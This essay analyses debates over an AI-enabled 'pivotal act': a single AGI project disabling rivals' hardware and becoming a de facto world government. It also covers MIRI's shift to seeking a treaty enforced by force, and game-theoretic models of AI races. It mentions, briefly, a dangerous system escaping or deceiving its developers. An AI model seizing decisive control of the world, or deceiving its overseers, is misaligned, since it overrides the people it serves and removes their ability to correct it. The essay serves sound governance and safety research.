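Suppose that the AI does exactly what its operators intend, and that they sincerely want to hand the future back. People would still have to settle several questions:

- Who had the authority to approve the act?
- Who enforces the ban on dangerous AI afterwards?
- How long does the ban last?
- Who can make the operators step back when it ends?

These questions could arise even if nobody plans a pivotal act. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that if AI progress speeds up enough, the first project to build AGI might soon be able to disarm every military and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. The project would then be a world government in practice, whether or not it meant to become one. A project capable of a pivotal act would have much the same power. Forethought makes its recommendations tentatively,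 but they are more detailed than anything in MIRI's list.

Forethought starts from the fact that somebody must decide what the AGI obeys. By default this would be the project's governing board. In a private company, power would probably end up with the chief executive or the largest shareholders, and neither has any experience of being accountable for political power. Forethought therefore prefers a project led by several governments, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. It would limit membership to democracies, partly because the United States is unlikely to hand so much power to the whole world. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by a strong leader or by the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project.

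Forethought argues that moving from one ruler to a government that represents a hundred million people increases representation by eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. This comparison helps show why avoiding a dictator matters so much. But the billions of people left out would have their own reasons to object, and some of them live in countries with nuclear weapons.

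Enforcement would be hard for a company. A LessWrong commenter asked what the successful AGI team is supposed to do after melting the GPUs, since every government on Earth would then consider it an enemy. A reader of Yudkowsky's six dimensions argued that in the longer term the operators would have to keep finding new things to stop, since people can compute with hardware other than GPUs. The operators would also be tempted to use their AI for purposes unrelated to safety. The reader thought that anyone in this position "becomes a kind of world government", and doubted that it would be stable even if the NSA or the UN Security Council ran it.

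The MIRI colleague who had published the document accepted that there would be serious risks and moral hazards whether a company, a government or a group of governments was in charge, but preferred tackling them to letting humanity die. The colleague objected to calling the plan "taking over the world" because people associate that phrase with wars and Hollywood films. The operators might instead debate with the rest of the world for a long time before anyone built a sovereign AI, though nothing in the plan would oblige them to.

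Even uploading researchers' minds might require enforcement. One defender of pivotal acts hoped the uploads would build a fully aligned AI that would persuade everyone to step back from danger, but granted that the uploads or their AI would have to stop anyone who was about to destroy the world.

A critic commenting on *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022), another of Soares's posts, similarly argued that safety is an ongoing process of preventing bad outcomes, and that no single system could provide it. In a later exchange, the critic said that the term "pivotal act" had bad associations because it suggested one dramatic, perhaps coercive, action that made everyone safe forever. The critic became more open to such acts if they proved necessary, and liked the advice about leaving no fingerprints.

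Forethought recommends making the arrangement explicitly temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years, as members of the international satellite organisation Intelsat did. Designing a good world government is very hard, and people should be able to do it better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. Forethought would also fix each country's share of the votes, because a country could otherwise gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. The shares would be weighted roughly by population, so that small countries didn't have wildly disproportionate influence. Forethought acknowledges that shares fixed today could become very unfair later, which is another reason to set a renegotiation date.

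Intelsat's members were states that could refuse to renew an agreement they disliked, and its satellites could not be used to disarm them. After a pivotal act, the AI's operators might be the only ones able to refuse. Paul Christiano's objection that nobody outside the lab could make the lab keep a promise also applies here. Joint control by several governments would help if no member could command the AI alone. Developers would have to build that restriction into the system before anyone used it, because the weaker parties would have little bargaining power afterwards.

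Forethought also wants countries outside the project to receive large benefits and credible assurances that the project won't later violate their sovereignty. Without these, they might steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the project. Forethought doesn't say what would make the assurances credible. Making them credible seems the hardest part, since outsiders would have reason to fear the project's new power.

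### How much time it would buy

MIRI's case depends on the act giving people enough time to think, but destroying hardware gives them a limited amount. Yudkowsky and Carl Shulman guessed that if the world lost ASML and its suppliers, rebuilding would take two to ten years. An AI that melted only existing GPUs would leave the factories intact, so replacements could arrive sooner unless someone kept destroying them. Researchers would also keep everything they had learned about building AGI.

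*Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* argues that time could run short even if the outside threat disappeared for good. In its main scenario, a group of people keep improving a method for enhancing human intelligence, and try each new version on only a quarter of the group in case of side effects. They build a limited AI that uploads them, keeps them calm and sane, and permanently removes the danger from every competing project. A majority can vote to launch a sovereign AI or to take away some members' votes.

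The most recently enhanced members then discover that the method has changed their values. If the others find out, they may disenfranchise these members, who therefore have a reason to launch a sovereign AI immediately. They also have a good chance of convincing the rest, because they are the most capable people in the group and probably the most persuasive. They could truthfully warn that another round of enhancement might change people's values again. The group might then launch a design that has existed for years but that nobody has examined properly.

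One published version of Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition proposal gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake, and nobody noticed for years. People clever enough to build exactly the AI they intend may still overlook such a flaw, which could be disastrous. The post compares this to a moon landing, where knowing how to put someone on the moon is quite different from knowing how doing so will change society.

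The scenario is very specific, and it doesn't show that such an outcome is likely. It makes generous assumptions about the AI to isolate a problem that would remain even if they held. A simpler version is easier to believe. Suppose ordinary citizens control the AI, and launching a sovereign takes a two-thirds majority in a referendum. One faction has the votes now, but its share of the population is shrinking every year, so it has a strong incentive to make its values permanent while it still can.

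Ordinary political competition is enough to cause this, so the operators' good intentions wouldn't prevent it. They could design the limited AI to refuse to launch any sovereign for, say, fifty years. Then no faction could gain by hurrying during that time, although the deadline might cause a similar scramble later. Choosing the fifty years would also be a political decision, made by the AI's designers.

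### When five groups could act

When several groups could each attempt a pivotal act, the unilateralist's curse makes a bad attempt more likely. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains that the decision then depends on the most optimistic judgement rather than the average one.

Suppose five groups could each carry out the same pivotal act, the act would be a mistake, and each group has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it wise. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41%. With ten groups, that chance rises to about 65%. In general, with *N* groups that each have an independent probability *p* of making the mistake, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

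Nobody in this calculation is reckless or selfish. The unilateralist's curse is also worse when the action can't be undone. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits to hunt, although many others could have done so and hadn't. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The 41% figure assumes the groups make mistakes independently, but AGI developers read the same papers and hire each other's staff. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance would be only 10%. The true figure for similar groups is probably in between. But shared mistakes make the groups' agreement less reassuring, because five developers who learned the same argument from the same essays don't provide five independent checks on it.

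*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people are wrong to think the unilateralist's curse affects any set of agents, however they reason. Bostrom and colleagues also show how rational agents could allow for it. Each agent should estimate the value of acting, assuming that everyone else has considered it and decided not to. In one of their models, a group should act only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds about half its typical error when there are two groups, or its full typical error when there are four. They doubt that real people can do this reliably, and a team that has prepared for years to save the world seems unlikely to do better.

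They therefore propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position reduce their chance of acting alone until the group's bias towards action disappears. People could do this by sharing information, following existing laws or holding a vote. They may keep their own opinions about the step as long as they don't act on them alone.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that it isn't clear that following the principle would have improved history, a point Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves. Dissidents and whistleblowers have often done good by acting against their peers' judgement. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successes may simply be more memorable than failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that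 a bias towards acting alone did them good. Even a good historical record is weak evidence about risks as large as those of a pivotal act, because historians can't have recorded a unilateral mistake that killed everyone.

The defenders' better answer is that waiting for agreement can be fatal too. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse when a single member can *spoil* a good step, as when a treaty needs every signatory to ratify it. If each of the five groups is 10% likely to misjudge the act in either direction, and they judge independently, the rule they follow makes an enormous difference:

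| Rule | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a necessary act never happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one group may act | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Someone who is sure that humanity will die without a pivotal act has good reason to fear the last rule. But these numbers support a majority vote. They justify one group acting alone only if a vote is impossible or the danger of missing a necessary act far outweighs the danger of a harmful one.

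Deciding who votes is harder. If only groups capable of the act take part, the vote excludes everyone who thought AGI too dangerous to build and so never gained the ability, which tilts the result towards acting. It also excludes the billions of people the act would affect. And a group might join the vote while intending to act whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues raise these problems but don't settle them.

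Soares would add that committees tend to decide badly, and that doing nothing while the world ends isn't a neutral choice. If a rival is three months from a lethal AGI, there may be no time for a vote. But a group can misjudge the deadline, and the group with the most alarming estimate is likely to act first. Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing on who votes and by what rule before anyone has such an AI. They would still need a way to find out that a project was close to building one, and enough time to meet.

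## Whether governments can be moved in time

Yudkowsky argues for a pivotal act on the assumption that governments will be too slow to stop every dangerous project. Critch proposes an alternative that relies on governments acting once a demonstration has alarmed them. Neither expectation had been tested much when the two men published their main arguments in 2022. Since then, MIRI has made persuading governments its first priority, and governments have begun to intervene in the release of the most capable AI models.

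### MIRI turns to governments

In March 2023, nine months after *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new AI training runs. MIRI as a whole also changed course that year, according to its strategy update for 2024. Its first objective was now to increase the chance that the major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its public communications would mostly serve that goal, and research would probably rank below both. If governments weren't ready for a moratorium, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to.

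MIRI gave two reasons. The first was that it had grown more doubtful that anyone would find technical solutions in time. Until recently it had placed much more hope in "some AI-alignment-mediated solution" to the spread of AGI, which would include pivotal acts. The second was that people outside the field had been more receptive than it would have predicted at the start of the year. Yudkowsky's article was TIME's most visited page for a week. Hundreds of scientists, along with the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

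MIRI thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, disagreed in a note to the update, expecting more from research and from influencing decision-makers at the AI companies than from hoping for substantial regulatory success within one to three years.

In May 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published a research agenda that compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. It rated the risks of each:

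| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countries build an off switch together and eventually halt dangerous AI | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The United States races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies carry on with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
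| Countries go slowly because rivals threaten to sabotage their projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of a team that favours the halt. The American project is the closest of the four to a pivotal act, because if it succeeded, one country would control everyone else's AI development. The team thinks some of the project's difficulties are so great that pursuing it would be unacceptably dangerous.

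Yudkowsky and Soares took the case for stopping to the general public in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, they reject the idea that well-meaning developers should hurry to build superintelligence before someone worse does. In their view, present methods don't produce AIs that do what their operators intend, so it doesn't matter who wins the race. They also say that the main obstacle to stopping is that world leaders don't realise the danger. In 2008, by contrast, Yudkowsky argued that strategies needing a majority take decades and enormous effort.

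These positions leave no room for an AI-enabled pivotal act at present, since the act would need the kind of system that MIRI wants governments to forbid. According to the 2024 update, Soares and Yudkowsky think people shouldn't attempt to align such a system at their current level of ability. They would rather enhance human intelligence first, for example by uploading people, and leave alignment to the smarter people. That resembles Arbital's example of the fifty uploaded researchers, but without an aligned AGI to build the scanner. MIRI still believes that one careless project can kill everyone, but it now treats this as a reason for a worldwide ban. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), its standing statement, says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a newsletter from June, still promoted the sample treaty as evidence that a global halt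 is possible.

### Did MIRI change its aim or only its method?

MIRI's defenders can say that its goal was always to end the acute risk period, that it thought an aligned AI was the likeliest way to do so, and that it changed its method when the evidence changed. The 2024 update still refers to ending the acute risk period, now perhaps through some new "megaproject". In the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, one commenter argues that MIRI hasn't given up on pivotal acts, since a worldwide ban on AI would be one, perhaps followed by a programme of intelligence enhancement. Such a ban would meet Arbital's definition, provided it lasted and people used the time well.

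A participant in MIRI's earlier discussions replied that MIRI had then thought a pivotal act required AGI. On this less flattering account, MIRI tried politics only after its technical work had failed. The dates partly support this. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI spent much of the next two years looking for a better plan. A MIRI employee, giving a personal view in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* also gives the main reason for the change as new evidence of how hard alignment is.

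Political evidence also seems to have influenced MIRI's decision to turn to governments in 2023. If the failure of its technical research had been reason enough, it could have done so in 2021. It waited until ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation and strangers had reacted better than expected.

By its own account, MIRI had mostly done alignment research and talked to technical audiences, and it was then surprised by how reasonable many non-specialists were when they first heard about the danger. For years, MIRI had supported the case for a pivotal act with a pessimistic forecast of how the public and governments would respond, but it had done little to test that forecast. MIRI did consider political alternatives, but it dismissed them on weaker evidence than it would have accepted in a technical argument.

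The new strategy has its own critics. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* describes it as baffling until one understands how much of it rests on a low opinion of human organisations. Even if alignment turned out to be fairly easy, MIRI's leaders would expect competition, rivalry and missed communication to ruin the attempt. The piece agrees, but gives almost no chance that humanity will give up strong AGI, and tentatively suggests slowing down while working hard on alignment. MIRI's low opinion of organisations also seems to count against a treaty, since competitive and disorganised people would have to negotiate and enforce it. MIRI can answer that stopping is simpler than aligning a superintelligence, and that governments could recover from some mistakes in a treaty.

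### An enforced halt also relies on force

In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a draft of the agreement it wants. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations), and the coalition would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much computation. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

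Limits on hardware wouldn't be enough, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by two-thirds every year. They would therefore also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable or much cheaper to train. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The team estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so it thinks governments could track many of the most important people. It admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that some of these powers could help an authoritarian government.

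Under the draft, if a country built superintelligence anyway, coalition members would normally try sanctions, visa bans and the UN Security Council first. As a last resort, they could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging AI projects with cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying hardware by military force, including in countries that never joined. In their notes, Scher and colleagues call this deterrent "core to the effectiveness of the agreement", and cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

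A single member could decide to attack if it had credible evidence, its response was necessary and proportionate, and it stated publicly what would make it stop. The agreement's Executive Council would review the attack, but the draft doesn't require the council to approve it beforehand. The unilateralist's curse therefore applies here too, but to the most alarmed government instead of the most optimistic AI developer. Other members would promise not to retaliate or treat a justified attack as aggression, but the country under attack might have made no such promise, and it might have nuclear weapons.

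A country couldn't escape the agreement's limits by leaving. It would have to give a year's notice and then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still attack it. According to the notes, enforcement of this kind can still fail, since North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

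MIRI's turn to politics answers only part of the complaint about consent. Yudkowsky had already written in TIME that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In dr_s's terms, this is regulation that a majority enforces on holdouts, who would experience much the same thing as the victims of a pivotal act. But governments would publish the rules in advance and could argue about them, and nobody would have to trust an AGI that might be misaligned, or a company that had secretly built one. The method is also less drastic than Yudkowsky's famous example. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips, which would give everyone more warning before a country could build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. They decided that this wasn't clearly worth the cost, because they think governments can track the chips.

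People who support a treaty disagree about how much force it would need. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that rational governments would rarely need force, because the prospect of conflict might be enough to restrain leaders who understood how dangerous an arms race was for everyone. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that leaders who expected superintelligence to kill their own children would sincerely keep to a treaty. But they think some governments might not believe this, so they want real monitoring and enforcement. Their assumption seems safer, because Yudkowsky's argument allows for no careless projects at all, and a government that doubts the danger is the most likely to run one.

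The narrow supply chain for advanced chips would make monitoring easier. According to an essay in Persuasion, one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, through a process comparable to the long, traceable one for making nuclear weapons. But under the draft, inspectors could visit a suspected site at short notice only if the whole Executive Council agreed. The United States and China would be its first members, so as written, either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence efforts, and by protecting whistleblowers and offering them asylum.

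Even a successful halt would have to end. Steven Byrnes, replying to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, understood Yudkowsky to think that the most people could hope for was an extra decade or two, after which they would need a different plan. Some readers of *New Report*, the LessWrong announcement of the draft agreement, objected that the draft has no exit plan. A defender answered that the agreement creates a body that can change the rules, and that the rival proposal under discussion has no better plan. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the ban, such as a field of alignment research with a record of solving its problems over many years. Governments would still have to judge whether researchers had met those conditions, under pressure from everyone who stood to profit from lifting the ban.

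### Have demonstrations moved governments?

Critch predicted that if companies showed alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, those outsiders would help bring in regulation. ChatGPT is the clearest case of an AI system changing outsiders' minds, and MIRI's change of strategy is partly evidence of this. But OpenAI released ChatGPT as a product, not as a warning, and the response in 2023 was mostly discussion. Four government initiatives in 2026 are a harder test of the prediction, because they involve power over what companies may build or release.

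A US executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The framework might help officials discover an alarming capability, but that doesn't make it a response to one. In early November, the administration was still withholding details of the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. That makes it hard for outsiders to check what prompted the order or what officials have learned from the tests.

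On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The forced withdrawal comes closest to what Critch predicted, because the government acted quickly against particular existing systems. It also counts against the view that governments can't act in time, since one department took two leading models off the market without a new law. Lawfare's analysis calls the overall result a licensing system in practice.

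The choice of models suggests that officials were worried about what the models could do, but it doesn't show that a demonstration caused the decision. The government's legal dispute with Anthropic that year over military uses of its AI is another possible explanation. Even if a capability did alarm officials, they only stopped the release of two finished models for 19 days, and didn't stop Anthropic or anyone else from training a more powerful one. This distinction is crucial for Yudkowsky, because he thinks a dangerous enough system could escape or deceive its developers before its release.

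Congress has been slower. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

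Crediting any of these bills to a particular demonstration would be a guess. But they show that some legislators now want powers of the kind Critch hoped for, and the limits on capability growth go well beyond checking finished products. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, however, would start only after 18 months. In Yudkowsky's best case in 2021, the first few developers of AGI would have between three months and two years before others caught up. On that timetable, a law passed after the first alarming AGI appeared could easily take effect too late, so legislators would need to act on warnings from weaker systems.

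Britain's initiative is international but less developed. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, in which Andy Burnham asks nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Existing systems may have made this forecast more believable, but he was not responding to a demonstration that the tipping point had arrived.

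Critch's prediction therefore has some support, but the cause he proposed remains hard to confirm. Governments have become much more willing to intervene as AI has become more capable. Demonstrations could be the reason, but so could public opinion, commercial rivalry or the military value of AI. Critch's plan also needs governments to respond to frightening abilities by limiting them, and officials who examine a model early may want to use it as well as restrain it.

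### What governments have not agreed

No binding international agreement limits the building of dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was concerned enough to accept a halt, and that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not yet exist. The American measures apply to one country's companies, and the Manchester Compact is still a proposal. Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years.

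Calls for stronger action continued through 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July report, co-written by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, that recommends a deal among the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. The plan would let several companies move slowly towards superintelligence under outside scrutiny, whereas MIRI wants them to stop. In September, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the AI race. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency required practical solutions. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for "another warning shot", which implies that earlier warnings have not been enough to produce a ban.

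Thiergart's doubts about quick regulatory success have held up fairly well over nearly three years. Yudkowsky's older pessimism has held up less well, because governments have been more interested, and sometimes faster, than he expected. But his case for a pivotal act depended only on governments failing to stop at least one dangerous project, and they haven't yet shown that they can stop them all.

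Delay also makes the task harder. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to watch shrinks at the same rate. The draft's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and two after the next, and by the third year a single chip would exceed it. The original limit has some slack, since 16 of these chips would need roughly two to four years for a training run of 10^24 FLOP. A few years of talks could use up that slack, and enforcing the ban would then require monitoring individual chips or finding some other method.

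## Whether planning a decisive act makes an AI race more dangerous

No leading AI company has announced that it intends to shut down its rivals, so nobody can directly observe the racing and fear that Andrew Critch predicted. The worry is older than his post. In the discussion of *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, James Miller quoted his book *Singularity Rising*, in which he argues that the first nation with an obedient "ultra-AI" could immediately end its rivals' AI projects. He wrote that rivals who knew this might go "full throttle" even if they understood that haste could destroy the world. Miller thought the *ability* to end other projects was frightening enough, even without the intention that Critch blames.

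### A race between two developers

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows when the prediction holds. Two equally able developers each choose to be careful or to rush. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one rushes, it always wins. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both are careful and 40% if at least one rushes. Winning is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth 0.

The last value to set is that of losing, which means living in a world where the other developer built a safe AGI first. Suppose losing is worth 0.8. If both developers take care, each can expect 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.81, while a developer who rushes alone can expect 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Now suppose the winner will shut the loser down, and losing is worth only 0.2. If both take care, each can then expect only 0.54, which is less than the 0.6 from rushing alone.

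| One developer's expected result | Losing is worth 0.8 | Losing is worth 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both are careful | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| It rushes and its rival is careful | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| It is careful and its rival rushes | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Both rush | 0.54 | 0.36 |

When losing is worth 0.2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both developers rush, and each ends up with 0.36 instead of the 0.54 it would get if both were careful. The chance of catastrophe quadruples, although the technology is the same. When losing is worth 0.8, the game is a trust dilemma, in which each developer wants to be careful if the other is careful and to rush if the other rushes. Being careful is then the better choice for a developer who thinks the rival is at least 22% likely to be careful. The game changes from one type to the other when losing is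 worth one third.

Defenders of pivotal acts can reply that a shutdown doesn't have to make losing so bad. If the winner stops dangerous AI, leaves everything else alone and hands the big decisions back, as Nate Soares proposed, the loser might still value losing at 0.8. Scott Alexander's essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives a reason to set that value higher. If an aligned AI compressed thousands of years of progress into a few, he argues, it would create so much wealth that almost any winner who wasn't a sadist would let everyone live well. He thinks Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all meet this low standard.

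The reply's logic is right, but the rival has to believe it. A rival that thinks 0.8 and 0.2 are equally likely will value losing at 0.5. It will then be careful only if it is at least 67% sure that the other developer is being careful. A company that plans to destroy other people's hardware without their consent will have trouble earning that much trust, even if its staff would keep every promise.

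The game also leaves out what happens after the first AGI, which is what worries Yudkowsky. Without a shutdown, the loser and others can go on to build their own. If five developers each build one carefully, with an independent 10% risk each time, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 41%. That is almost the same as the 40% risk from a single rushed race that ends in a successful shutdown. The shutdown is the safer option if there are more developers or if they are careless, as Yudkowsky expects, but not if they are fewer or more careful. The comparison also assumes that the hurried winner has a 60% chance of building a safe AGI, which is far higher than Yudkowsky would estimate.

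### Enmity and secrecy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled the effect of hostility between developers nine years before Critch's post. In the model, each team has a random level of ability and chooses a safety level, with less safety allowing more speed. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. Losing is worth 1 minus "enmity", so the values of 0.8 and 0.2 in the game above correspond to enmities of 0.2 and 0.8.

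If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), where *e* is enmity, *n* is the number of teams and μ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. The chance is zero once μ is at least *en*. For two teams and μ = 1, the formulas give these results:

| What the teams know | Disaster risk at enmity 0.2 | Disaster risk at enmity 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
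| Nobody's ability | 0% | 37.5% |
| Only their own ability | 44% | 63% |
| Everyone's ability | 19% | 59% |

More enmity raises the risk in every row, which supports Critch's argument if a planned shutdown increases enmity. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. When enmity is high and teams have no information about ability, increasing the number of teams to five raises the risk from 37.5% to 75%.

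Oddly, teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's ability, because they can't tell whether cutting safety would help. A team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, so the model's result doesn't clearly favour a secretive project. The teams of Armstrong and colleagues choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A firm has less reason to speed up if it expects its rival to do the same in response. If it can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before the rival responds, which makes speeding up more attractive.

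Real AI companies compete over years and watch each other closely, so the newer model seems the better guide. It counts against Yudkowsky's idea of an adequate project, which would keep its research secret and might have an AGI for a year or more before using it.

### Whether fear of catastrophe restrains anyone

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that rational states would slow down AI development if the possible disaster were bad enough. They accept the usual argument for racing, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and they treat being at an adversary's mercy as a worst-case outcome for a state. But they also expect a race to lead to war, loss of control of the AI, or the end of democracy in the winning country.

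The illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks the other is at least 11% likely to do so. Losing is the worst outcome, but winning isn't much better. The two-developer game changes in a similar way if rushing is more dangerous. Once rushing raises the chance of catastrophe above 46%, mutual caution can be stable even when losing is worth only 0.2.

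Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state would build superintelligence despite the risk. Suppose the United States thinks that building it carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers equally bad. The United States will build, even though every human life is at stake. Someone who trusted China more might decide not to build, with the same estimate of the technical danger.

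Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, vary the winner's advantage. In their model, each state chooses to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Under their formula, if two evenly matched states are fairly certain how much capability superintelligence requires, a mutual pause in a winner-takes-all race can be stable only if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the winner's advantage falls by 30%, the threshold drops to about 0.8. They assume the race stops as soon as one state succeeds, which fits the case of a pivotal act because such an act is supposed to stop the race.

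In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion about fear. Tan argues that once a race is under way, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision, because everyone suffers it whoever causes it. The two-developer game has a small version of this effect. Once one developer is rushing, the risk is 40% whatever the other does, so the other may as well try to win. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which rational players deploy an AI despite expecting a loss, and thinks smaller disasters won't shrink it.

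Much of the disagreement comes from when the players choose. Tan contrasts this result with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide before the race begins and can cooperate if they would lose more from misalignment than they would gain by moving first. Tan instead treats the rival's acceleration as given. But even in Tan's model, the suicide region disappears if the winner shares enough of the prize with the loser. Critch's concern therefore holds whether or not fear of catastrophe deters anyone, because a plan to disable the losers does the opposite of sharing the prize.

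*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. If that suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in certain disaster, even when both firms are rational. The model doesn't include a winner who shuts down the loser, so it can't show what a pivotal act would do. Still, a company whose staff believe that only their own victory can save humanity might look to its rival like a firm that will never stop.

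These models could easily make pivotal acts seem more important to the race than they are. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three companies race for an ordinary commercial prize and nobody threatens to disable anyone. They get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and sets the strength of the commercial contest so that companies race at that speed. The figures are not evidence of how dangerous the real race is, but they do show how far ordinary competition could drive one.

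Gan also finds that restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule for everyone. By the same reasoning, if a single company renounced pivotal acts, its competitors would probably not slow down much. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, does not slow the race in Gan's model either. It commits the companies to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

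### Sabotage before the act

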